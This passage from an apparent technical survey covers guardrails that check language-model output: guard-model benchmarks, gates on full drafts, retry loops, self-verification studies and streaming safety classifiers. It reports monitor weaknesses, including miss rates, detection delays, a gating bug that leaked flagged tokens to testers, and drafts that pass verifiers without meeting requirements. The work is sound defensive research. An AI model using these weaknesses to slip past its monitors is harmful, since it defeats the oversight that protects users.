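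Zhao and colleagues also built a test, BabelSafe, from 17 regulatory documents, including the EU AI Act and China's rules on generative AI. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language. The team then generated requests and replies that broke or followed these rules, in 13 language settings. Simple requests break a rule fairly openly, while indirect requests put the same violation in professional or bureaucratic language. The replies are deliberately borderline. The table gives F1 scores for six of the guards tested, with the average time per verdict.

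| Guard | Rule in prompt | Simple requests | Indirect requests | Replies | Seconds per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | no | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | no | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | no | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| BabelGuard-1.5B | no | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | yes | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 13.3 |
| BabelGuard-7B | yes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.5 |

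The guards at the bottom of the table scored low largely because they did not cover the rules being tested. Only the policy-reading guards received the rule that each text was meant to test, and many of the rules concern obligations, such as labelling AI-generated content or keeping a human in charge, that a list of harm categories leaves out. The ability to read a policy did not make gpt-oss-safeguard better than PolyGuard-Qwen at recognising ordinary harms. It averaged 0.71 on six older safety tests, compared with 0.77 for PolyGuard-Qwen. The two BabelGuard models had a further advantage because their makers trained them on examples generated from the same rules and templates as the test.

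The scores on replies matter most for a gate on complete drafts, and they are poor. BabelGuard-7B missed 51% of the violating replies and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 56%, though both raised almost no false alarms. An operator might accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, but can't make that trade with a guard that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

Reading a policy also takes time. gpt-oss-safeguard needed 13 seconds per text, over a hundred times as long as Llama Guard 3 8B, because it reasons about the policy at length before it answers. BabelGuard-7B saves time by generating several tokens in parallel, but it still has to write an explanation. All of these timings come from one graphics processor running general-purpose software, so the ratios between them are more informative than the absolute times. Specialised hardware could cut the delay for simple verdicts. Manohararajah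 and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that their guard model, which covers six languages, would return a verdict within a millisecond on a chip they have designed but not yet manufactured.

BabelGuard-7B's scores varied little between languages. Its F1 score on replies ranged from 0.62 in German to 0.68 in French and Spanish, and on simple requests from 0.95 to 0.99. These scores are only loosely comparable because each language has its own set of rules, with 157 drawn from the Chinese documents and 10 from the Turkish draft bill. The model had also trained on all of these languages, most of which are widely spoken, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would do in a language with few speakers.

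### Can an operator swap the policy without retraining?

A policy-reading guard is appealing because its policy is just text, so a company can give it new rules the same day it adopts them. However, changing the text doesn't guarantee that the guard's verdicts will change accordingly.

According to *SingGuard* (2026), a guard trained on fixed labels tends to judge text by its surface features, and may keep doing so even when the prompt contains a new policy. If the shop starts allowing refunds as store credit, a guard that has learned to associate store credit with violations may go on flagging it. To counter this, SingGuard's training data pairs the same text with different policies, with the correct label recomputed for each. The data also varies how each policy is presented, so that the model can't rely on rule order, prompt length or category titles.

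High scores on familiar rules are weak evidence that a guard model uses the policy it is given. BabelGuard-7B scored 0.97 on simple requests with the relevant rule in the prompt and 0.95 with no rule. A fair test needs rules absent from training. Zhao and colleagues left a random tenth of their rules out of a first round of training, tested the model on them, and then trained it on them too. The F1 scores on texts about the held-back rules were as follows.

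| BabelGuard-7B | Simple requests | Indirect requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the rule, rule not in prompt | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Before training on the rule, rule in prompt | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| After training on the rule, rule in prompt | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The central claim holds in part. Putting an unfamiliar rule in the prompt gave a little over half of the improvement gained by combining the rule with further training. For replies, swapping in the rule came close to retraining, but mainly because retraining did not work well either. The model missed 58% of violating replies before retraining and 50% after. The benchmark's training examples were all requests, which may be one reason.

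The held-back rules also came from the same documents as the training rules and had the same style. A shop's refund policy differs more from the training rules than the held-back rules did. Zhao and colleagues describe adapting to an entirely new regulatory system as an open problem.

*DynaGuard* went further and gave its guard policies it had never seen, taken from IFEval, a set of tasks whose instructions a program can check. When the guard found a violation, it explained the problem, and a small model, Ministral-8B, rewrote the reply. Ministral-8B's accuracy rose to 63.8%, and none of the other guards tested could handle the new policies. The experiment shows that a guard can act on unfamiliar rules, although a code verifier would need less compute and be more reliable for these particular ones.

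Policy length is another difficulty because a real policy has many rules, and the operator doesn't know in advance which one a draft will break. With three to six rules in the prompt, BabelGuard-7B did about as well as before on requests, and its F1 score on a sample of replies was 0.60. A policy of forty rules could well be harder. An operator that changes its policy can skip retraining the guard but still needs labelled replies to find out what the guard now misses.

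### When people disagree about the rule

People have to label those replies, and they may disagree. Suppose the shop forbids its assistant to promise a refund before a manager approves it, and a draft reads, "You should see your money by Friday." One employee will call that a promise and another an estimate. If they can't agree, the guard has no correct verdict to learn.

More specific rules help raters agree. Glaese and colleagues had pairs of raters judge the same conversations and scored their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.37 on whether the model had said anything harmful, and 0.53 on whether it had broken any of the specific rules. Some of Sparrow's rules also state exceptions, such as the ban on financial advice, which allows general questions about investment. But even with short rules and raters who had completed a tutorial, agreement was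 still far from perfect.

BabelSafe has the same problem at a larger scale. Five language models labelled each text against its rule, and Zhao and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of them agreed. The team then asked ten people to judge each text in a sample. Individual answers matched the label 88% of the time for simple requests but only 73% of the time for replies. The majority of the ten agreed with the label for 83% of the replies. When a guard disagrees with the benchmark about a reply, the guard may therefore sometimes be right. The filtering also removed the texts on which the labelling models were most divided, but an operator has to handle drafts like those too.

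Some of the disagreement reflects differing views rather than error. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote LaMDA's safety objectives for American society and point out that some groups are offended by behaviour that others find reasonable. A majority vote decides the label but doesn't resolve such disagreements. The researchers did not study who disagreed with whom, so the threshold in LaMDA's filter enforced the majority view of a group in which people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented.

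### Holding back the whole reply

Two systems from 2026 build a gate around the complete draft. The first, by Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, protects small models that companies run on their own machines. It screens each request on arrival and then puts the finished reply through four checks:

1. A filter looks for harmful or forbidden material.
2. A semantic check looks for harmful meaning that the filter's explicit rules may not catch.
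3. A consistency check generates several more versions of the answer and compares them. If they disagree, the model may be making things up.
4. If the system retrieved documents to answer the question, the model judges whether they support the reply.

If the reply fails, the user receives a safe alternative. The operator can edit the rules and thresholds in configuration files without changing the model.

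The output checks add little when the check on requests is working. With both in place, 0.25% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, led to an unsafe answer. Removing the output checks left that rate unchanged, because the check on requests had stopped nearly everything. Removing only the check on requests raised the rate to 6.75%, and removing both raised it to 16.5%. The output checks therefore work as a second line of defence, but they are rarely needed on HarmBench.

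They are more useful for failures that begin in the reply, but the results are uneven. On a test that Zhou and colleagues assembled, the system correctly handled 97% of the cases about invented facts but only 70% of those about unsafe output. Many of the errors involved value judgments, such as comparisons between protected groups. The 97% probably overstates how well the system handles invented facts, because its consistency check had an F1 score of only 0.43 on a separate set of 400 answers chosen to be confusing, 64 of which contained invented facts.

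The fourth check, like the one for the shop's payment rule, depends on information outside the reply. When Zhou and colleagues withheld only the retrieved documents from the check, the share of correct decisions fell from 96% to 69.5%. Most of the new errors were false alarms, and the share of replies blocked rose from 5.5% to 34%.

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSM, a system that judges a draft from the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes each token, rather than from the text. LMSM can use two kinds of signal. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a kind of behaviour from the activations. Features are internal signals that interpretability researchers have already extracted from a model, and they often respond to a single concept. Each rule sets a threshold for one or more signals and specifies what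 happens when they exceed it. The system can refuse the request or stop the reply. No rule can overturn another's refusal, so adding a rule can only make the policy stricter.

The gate holds the whole reply until the model finishes, but it does not always check all of it. In the setting that uses less compute, the gate applies the rules once, after token 64, to the request and the reply up to that point. Answers that end before then are never checked, and the operator decides in advance whether to release them. The other setting checks after every token. In tests, it refused more harmless requests than the single check did, and it also let through more harmful replies on HarmBench.

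Zhang and colleagues compared the cheaper setting with Llama Guard 3 as a filter on finished replies. Another guard model, WildGuard, judged the results.

| Check | Harmful replies released, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| LMSM with probes | 1.7% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

The two checks evidently miss different replies, which is a good reason to run both. The absolute rates of harmful replies depend heavily on which classifier judges them. On HarmBench requests unlike any used in development, LMSM cut the rate from 36.2% to 2.2% according to Llama Guard 3, and from 50.1% to 8.4% according to HarmBench's own classifier.

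Much of the engineering in LMSM is meant to ensure that each verdict reaches the right reply. A server processes many users' requests together and reshuffles them as some finish and others arrive. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of the software that tracks which signals belong to which request, LMSM, set to check every token, released 878 replies that it had previously refused. LMSM also records whether each planned check ran, and if one fails to run, the user receives a refusal.

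The record of each refusal lists the rule responsible, its score and threshold, the token at which it acted, and the policy version. An operator can use this record to find and switch off a rule that causes too many false alarms, which was not possible with LaMDA's single safety score. However, a rule may respond to more than its name suggests. One cybercrime rule responded to 89% of requests about cybercrime and also to 27% of requests about other illegal activities.

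An operator changes the policy in LMSM by switching rules on and off in a configuration file, which works well for existing rules. With only the cybercrime rule active, the share of cybercrime requests that produced a harmful reply fell from 46.5% to 1.0%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 2.7%. But the operator can't add a rule by writing a sentence. To stop its assistant from promising refunds too early, the shop would have to either find a feature that responds to such promises or collect labelled examples to train a probe, and then set a threshold.

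## Checking, retrying and repairing drafts (2023–2024)

A gate that blocks a draft leaves the customer without an answer. In 2023, several toolkits for building applications on language models offered the same remedy, which is to tell the model which rule it broke and ask again:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. The software runs a list of verifiers on the draft.
3. If every verifier passes it, the software releases it.
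4. If one reports a violation, the software sends the model a new prompt with the original request, the failed draft and the broken rule.
5. The model writes another draft, and the software runs the verifiers again.
6. After a fixed number of failures, the software gives up and sends a refusal or another fallback.

The loop needs no access to token probabilities or activations, so it works with any model a company can reach over the internet. But the customer has to wait until a draft passes, and each retry costs at least as much as the first attempt.

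### The toolkits

Rajpal (2023), in *Trust, but Verify*, described the check-and-retry loop in Guardrails AI, an open-source toolkit from a company Rajpal co-founded. In the talk's example, a customer asks a help-centre chatbot how to change a password, and the model invents the location of the setting. A verifier compares the answer with the help articles the system retrieved and finds no support for that location. The toolkit returns the answer to the model with the relevant articles and an explanation of the problem, and the model's second answer passes.

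Asking again is one of six actions a developer can choose for each requirement. A draft might promise a refund tomorrow when the shop's help pages say refunds take five working days.

| Action | What happens to the draft |
|---|---|
| Re-ask | The model rewrites it after reading what was wrong |
| Filter | The software deletes the sentence about timing |
| Fix | The software replaces "tomorrow" with "within five working days" |
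| Fallback | Another system answers the customer |
| Refrain | The assistant declines to answer |
| No-op | The software records the violation and sends the draft anyway |

A developer can use the last option, which blocks nothing, to count a new verifier's false alarms before letting the verifier block output.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit includes a simpler check with no retry. *LLM Self-Check*, from NVIDIA, explains that the software sends the draft to a language model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is illegal, unethical or harmful. If the answer is yes, the user receives a fixed refusal. An operator can run several checks in sequence, each with its own question and model, and the process stops when one of them blocks the draft. NVIDIA warns that its sample questions are only a starting point. Models that write a reasoning trace also need a high token limit, because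 they may reach the limit before they answer. The software treats an empty answer as unsafe, so it may refuse a good reply.

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, checks each answer against all its rules in one additional call to a language model. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026), the rules exclude personal information, advice on anything illegal, political rhetoric and other material. The model returns "False" if the answer triggers no rules, or "True" with the numbers of the rules it triggers, such as "3, 4", which the software translates into names. Staff can therefore see which rules were triggered without a separate call for each rule. The documentation does not describe a retry.

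*LLM with Guardrails*, an example workflow for Conductor, an open-source program that runs multi-step jobs, allows only one repair. A small model checks the draft against the policy and, if the draft fails, writes a specific instruction for correcting it. A larger model applies that instruction and changes nothing else. The small model then checks the result, and a second failure ends the job with an error message. The small model isn't given the customer's request, so nothing in the request can influence its judgment, but it also can't check whether the reply answers the question. The finished job returns both the original draft and the repaired one, so the shop's software must select the right one to send.

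### Hard assertions and soft suggestions

DSPy is a framework for writing programs that combine several language model calls. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) added two commands to it, Assert and Suggest. Both test a condition and, if it fails, retry the call with the earlier output and an error message in the prompt. If the condition still fails when the retries run out, Assert halts the program with an error, while Suggest logs a warning and lets the program continue. A shop might use Assert for "no card number in the reply" and Suggest for "fewer than 100 words".

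The experiments mainly used Suggest with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one task the model wrote multiple-choice quizzes in JSON, and in another it answered questions in the form of a tweet. Singhvi and colleagues compared retries with putting worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives results for combining the two and also using the assertions to select the examples. The figures are percentages on 500 test questions.

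| | Plain prompt | Retries | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: valid JSON | 37.6 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Quiz: right answer among the choices | 34.8 | 76.6 | 92.8 | 94.6 |
| Quiz: valid overall | 30.5 | 70.5 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Tweet: no hashtags | 19.8 | 67.6 | 100 | 96.2 |
| Tweet: contains the right answer | 46.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 49.2 |
| Tweet: faithful to the source | 79.0 | 70.4 | 65.6 | 68.0 |
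| Tweet: overall quality | 30.5 | 30.6 | 32.8 | 45.0 |

Retries more than doubled the share of valid quizzes, but examples alone did better and needed no second attempt. Constrained decoding would also have guaranteed valid JSON without retries.

For tweets, retries removed many of the hashtags but did not change overall quality, because fewer tweets contained the right answer or stayed faithful to the source. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that the suggestions conflicted, so that fixing one fault brought back another. A developer who wants all the requirements to hold at once therefore has to rerun every verifier after a repair, including those that the previous draft passed. About a third of the tweets still had hashtags after the retries, and the program returned them anyway because it used Suggest. Assert would have stopped the program.

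### What a fallible verifier releases

Suppose a verifier passes 95% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones, and 60% of drafts are good. Out of 1,000 drafts, it releases 570 good ones and 40 bad ones, so 6.6% of the released drafts are bad. If customers ask about something the model handles poorly, and only 5% of drafts are good, the same verifier releases about 48 good drafts and 95 bad ones, so 67% of the released drafts are bad.

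In general, let g be the share of drafts that are good, a the share of good drafts that pass, and b the share of bad drafts that pass. The share of released drafts that are bad is

(1 − g)b / (ga + (1 − g)b).

This formula does not include the number of attempts. If every retry is an independent draft with the same chance of being good, a draft that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first. Retries only make it more likely that some draft passes. For the difficult requests, a draft is released 14% of the time with one attempt and 90% of the time with fifteen. The share of customers who receive a bad answer then rises from 9.5% to 60%, and most of them would have received the fallback if only one attempt had been allowed.

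The problem is worse when some requests are easy and others are difficult. If half the requests are of each kind, 18% of released drafts are bad with one attempt and 37% with unlimited attempts. Drafts for easy requests usually pass on the first attempt, so most retries go to requests that the model answers badly.

Feedback can improve on this if it makes the next draft more likely to be good. It can also steer the model toward drafts that pass the verifier without meeting the requirement. Conductor gives that risk as a reason for stopping after one repair. The most dependable remedy is a stricter verifier. If it passed only 1% of bad drafts, the share of accepted drafts that are bad would fall from 67% to 17% on the difficult requests.

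### Can a model judge its own drafts?

A sound verifier is one that never passes a bad draft, so b is zero and every released draft is good, however poor the model's average draft. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed a design that relies on sound verifiers. The language model suggests plans, and a set of critics tests them. Hard critics are programs that check correctness, including budgets, timing and whether each action is possible. Soft critics judge style and may be language models. The system releases a plan only when all the hard critics accept it. Otherwise, it sends the critics' objections back to the model.

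The guarantee is only as good as the description of the world that people give the critics. A hard critic can confirm that a refund goes to the payment method in the shop's order record, but not that the record is right. Sound critics also can't help much if the model rarely suggests a good plan. On a travel-planning test, the best prompting methods for GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 0.7% of the time. Adding critics raised success about sixfold, but most requests still ended without a valid plan.

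Kambhampati and colleagues rejected the idea of letting a language model judge its own plans. They argued that a model that can't reliably write good plans shouldn't be expected to recognise them either. Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one for an algorithm, but in their view a language model mostly retrieves text that resembles what it has seen. Their evidence included Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. When researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, GPT-4's success rate fell from 34% to 4%, even though the puzzle's logic was unchanged.

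In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers. They used four kinds of problem, with 100 of each: making 24 from four numbers, colouring a graph so that linked points differ, Blocksworld, and its renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in a separate call and tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a sound program replaced GPT-4 as the judge. In some of these, the program reported only that an answer was wrong, while in others it identified the first error. In the simplest set-up, GPT-4 received the original question again, with no feedback, until the program accepted an answer or GPT-4 had given 15. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

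| | One answer | GPT-4 judges | Program says "wrong" | Program names first error | Program, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-judging helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 96% of the correct answers it was shown, so the loop threw away good solutions and ended with worse ones. In the Game of 24, it rejected 21% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones. Only 5% of its first answers were correct, so at these rates the formula above implies that about 71% of the first answers it accepted would be wrong.

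Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of a retry loop comes from making many guesses and having a sound verifier, and little comes from the content of the feedback. Three of the four rows support this. The exception is Blocksworld, where the model solved 87% of problems when told its first error and 60% when told only that its answer was wrong. Feedback evidently helps when the model can act on it, and later systems provide it while the model is still reasoning.

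Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind then obtained much better results from self-judging in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They gave the model the conditions that each action requires and told it to take the actions one at a time, check that the conditions held, and write down the resulting state. On a Blocksworld set with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of problems without checking and 85.5% with it. When the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, it solved 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a program as judge. Self-judging with voting also raised its score on the renamed puzzle from 22.3% to 37.8%.

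The wording of the judging prompt strongly affected the success rate. On a set of problems with up to seven blocks, the model succeeded 79.5% of the time with the full prompt. Removing the action definitions and the three numbered steps lowered this to 64.0%. Also removing the instruction to verify each action lowered it to 57.5%, just above the rate of about 56% without checking. More thorough checking required more model calls, with about six per problem for the full prompt and 14 for five-way voting.

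These results contradict the general claim that language models can't check their own plans, but they don't weaken the case for sound verifiers. Bohnet and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that the model had accepted, which a sound verifier would have rejected. On the test set with up to seven blocks, self-judging reached 79.5%, compared with 92.7% for the program. Planning problems suit this kind of checking because every action has explicit conditions. The shop could write its refund policy as explicit conditions, but not its wish for a courteous tone.

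Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models would probably do better on the same puzzles. However, progress on puzzles doesn't show how well models judge ordinary text. In the BabelSafe tests, guard models from 2025 and 2026 still missed more than half of the violating replies.

### Where the requirements come from

A retry loop needs a list of requirements, and developers often build one without realising it, because they usually add an instruction to the prompt when a model does something wrong during testing. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) built *SPADE*, a tool that turns these edits into verifiers. In their example, developers at a streaming service write a prompt for explaining why a customer might like a film. They first ask for a concise note, then set a limit of 100 words, and later forbid any mention of race or ethnicity. For each edit, GPT-4 describes the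 requirement a good output should meet, then writes a short program to test it. If the requirement is vague, the program checks it by querying a language model.

Some of these programs tested the wrong thing. In an early version of the tool, GPT-4 wrote code to check a ban on unrelated ideas, but the code searched the output for phrases such as "unrelated". Such a check makes coverage look better than it is, because the requirement is listed as tested without really being tested.

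SPADE also produced too many checks, often more than 50 for a handful of edits. In one application that suggested outfits, 67 checks each had a false-alarm rate of at most 25% on a set of labelled outputs, but together they flagged 88% of the good outputs. SPADE therefore selects a smaller set of checks whose combined false-alarm rate stays below that limit. For the outfit application it kept 40 checks, which flagged 22% of good outputs but caught only 62% of bad ones, compared with 97% for the original 67.

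Across nine applications, selecting checks cut the average false-alarm rate from 32% to 10%, but also cut the share of bad outputs caught from nearly 100% to 93%. Shankar and colleagues selected and evaluated the checks on the same outputs, about 75 per application, so results on new outputs would probably be worse.

Prompt edits also record only the problems a developer has already noticed. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people discovering others while using EvalGen, a tool that suggests requirements, which the user can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. Nine professionals tried it, most of them on a task where a model had to list the well-known people, companies and other entities named in tweets.

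The participants kept changing what they wanted, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some added requirements when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the requirements they already had. Two participants first rejected any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. One participant marked outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks.

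Participants also interpreted the same requirement differently. All of them had a requirement against hashtags, but one took it to mean that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted the model to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which searched for the "#" character and suited only the second participant.

Having people choose the requirements improved the checks in one of two comparisons with SPADE. For product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while both flagged 39% of good ones. For summaries of medical calls, both tools caught a third of the bad outputs and flagged 10% of the good ones. In a retry loop, either tool's checks would send 39% of good product descriptions back for rewriting and release two-thirds of the bad medical summaries.

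The study can't show how long criteria keep drifting, because its nine participants worked in sessions of only about an hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants were adapting their requirements to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces different outputs. If the shop changes its model, it may need to grade a fresh sample of replies before it can trust the miss and false-alarm rates it measured with the old model.

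## Stopping a reply while it is being written (2025–2026)

Retry loops and gates on complete drafts make the user wait. At 50 tokens a second, a 400-token reply takes eight seconds to write. A streaming application can start showing the reply almost at once, but if the check finishes late, the user has already read the violation. One compromise is to delay the displayed text slightly and check for violations during the delay.

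### How much text to hold back

Suppose the application always holds back the newest 25 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the first text appears half a second late, and the rest follows at normal speed. If the reply starts to break a rule at token 200, that token reaches the screen when the model writes token 225. The user sees part of the violation only if the verifier needs more than 25 tokens to detect it.

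Suppose the system holds back B tokens, generates v tokens per second, and has a verifier that reads d tokens of a violation before it reacts. The delay is B / v seconds, and the user sees d − B tokens of the violation, or none if d ≤ B.

*Run One, Get Two* (2026) measured this detection delay on 813 unsafe replies. One of the detectors was Qwen3Guard Stream, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team that returns a verdict after every token. Its median delay was 7 tokens when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless replies, and 17 tokens when it allowed them on 1%. The paper's own detector, ToRA, had median delays of 5 and about 8 tokens at the same limits. A 25-token buffer would keep the whole violation from the user in at least half of the detected cases, even at the 1% limit.

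A buffer doesn't help when the verifier misses the violation altogether. At the 5% limit, both detectors caught about 84% of the unsafe replies, so users would have seen the other 16% in full.

The verifier must also keep up with the model, which writes a token every 20 milliseconds in this example. The guards timed in *Predict, Don't React* took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per verdict.

### A written constitution and a score for every token

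In January 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a system that checks each reply as it streams, to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The requirements are in a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and add a pool of ordinary harmless requests. They then train two classifiers on this data, one that reads the user's request and one that reads the reply.

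Unlike policy-reading guards, the finished classifiers don't read the constitution, so an operator who changes a rule has to generate new examples and retrain.

The output classifier is a language model with an extra output that gives, after each token, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If this score passes a threshold, the gate stops the reply. Training minimises

λ · L(text) + Σ BCE(y, pₜ),

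where the sum runs over every token in the reply. Here y is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L(text) is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier from fitting the labels too closely, and λ sets its weight.

During training, the researchers gradually replace the current score with the highest score so far. This matches how the gate works, because a single score above the threshold ends the reply and a lower score later can't restart it.

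An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The improved version had a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for the model alone.

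The 0.38-point figure is for a policy that covered only chemical weapons. With a constitution that covered all four kinds of weapon, the same method had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, so a broader policy may well cause more false alarms.

A correct verdict also doesn't help if the gate fails to act on it. While outside testers tested the prototype, a software error let them receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, or about 2.6 seconds of text at 50 tokens a second.

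### Judging the reply with its prompt

An output classifier without access to the request can misclassify a reply whose meaning depends on it. For example, "Yes, that amount is fine" could be about sugar or a dangerous chemical. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced Anthropic's two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request as the model writes it. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

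The researchers offset that extra computation by checking exchanges in stages. A lightweight classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The first stage needs a low threshold for flagging, because a violation it misses never reaches the stronger classifier. This low threshold doesn't lead to many refusals of harmless requests, because a first-stage flag only triggers a closer check.

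If the strong classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs c, and a share e of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

c + e.

In the first version, the first-stage classifier was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the strong classifier, and about 10% of traffic went on to the strong one. If one run of the strong classifier counts as 1 unit, the average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it.

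The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe computes a weighted sum of activations that the protected model has already produced, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. With c close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average computation falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier figure.

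For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
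| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

If the system in the first row added about as much compute as the 23.7% Sharma and colleagues reported, the final version would add less than 1%, which makes it practical to check every reply. There is less evidence that protection improved, because the four figures in the last column are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 weaknesses respectively.

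Cunningham and colleagues also say that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. But their version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture explains little of that drop. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them.

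Other companies have reached similar designs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe decides when its score is very high or very low and sends the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model. This combination produced fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to read a model's activations at every token. With thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless examples, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while a large language model reading the text detected 72.7%. Running the classifier on an additional graphics processor reduced the server's output by 0.6%. Like LMSM, these systems work only where the operator can access the model's activations.

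### Forecasting how a text will end

The idea of judging an unfinished text by its likely ending is older than these guards. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used it to steer what a model writes. FUDGE trains a predictor on the beginnings of many texts. Every beginning gets the label of the complete text, such as formal or informal, so the predictor learns to estimate how the text will turn out. During generation, FUDGE combines this estimate with the model's own probabilities:

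P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(a | x₁…xᵢ) · P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁).

Here xᵢ is the next token and a is the property that the finished text should have. The last term is the model's ordinary probability for the token, and the term before it is the predictor's estimate of the probability that a text beginning this way will have the property. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. This is the product p(t) · v(t) that corrects the distortion caused by token masks, with a trained predictor supplying v(t).

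For example, the shop's rule forbids promising a refund before a manager approves it. After "You will get your money", the model gives "by" a probability of 60% and "once" 40%. The predictor estimates a 20% chance that the reply will comply after "by" and a 90% chance after "once". Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.12 and 0.36. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.25 and 0.75, so FUDGE picks "by" 25% of the time and "once" 75%.

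Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on rhyming couplets. They gave GPT-2 the first line, and it had to write a second that had the right metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. GPT-2 never succeeded on its own, while a version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear", and the model wrote "pretty" before "clear", which brought the line to the required ten syllables.

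FUDGE makes a reply more likely to have the desired property but can't guarantee it, because the predictor makes mistakes and the software considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. A streaming guard makes the same kind of prediction but uses it to stop the reply when the estimated risk is too high, without changing the model's probabilities.

### What the label on a partial text means

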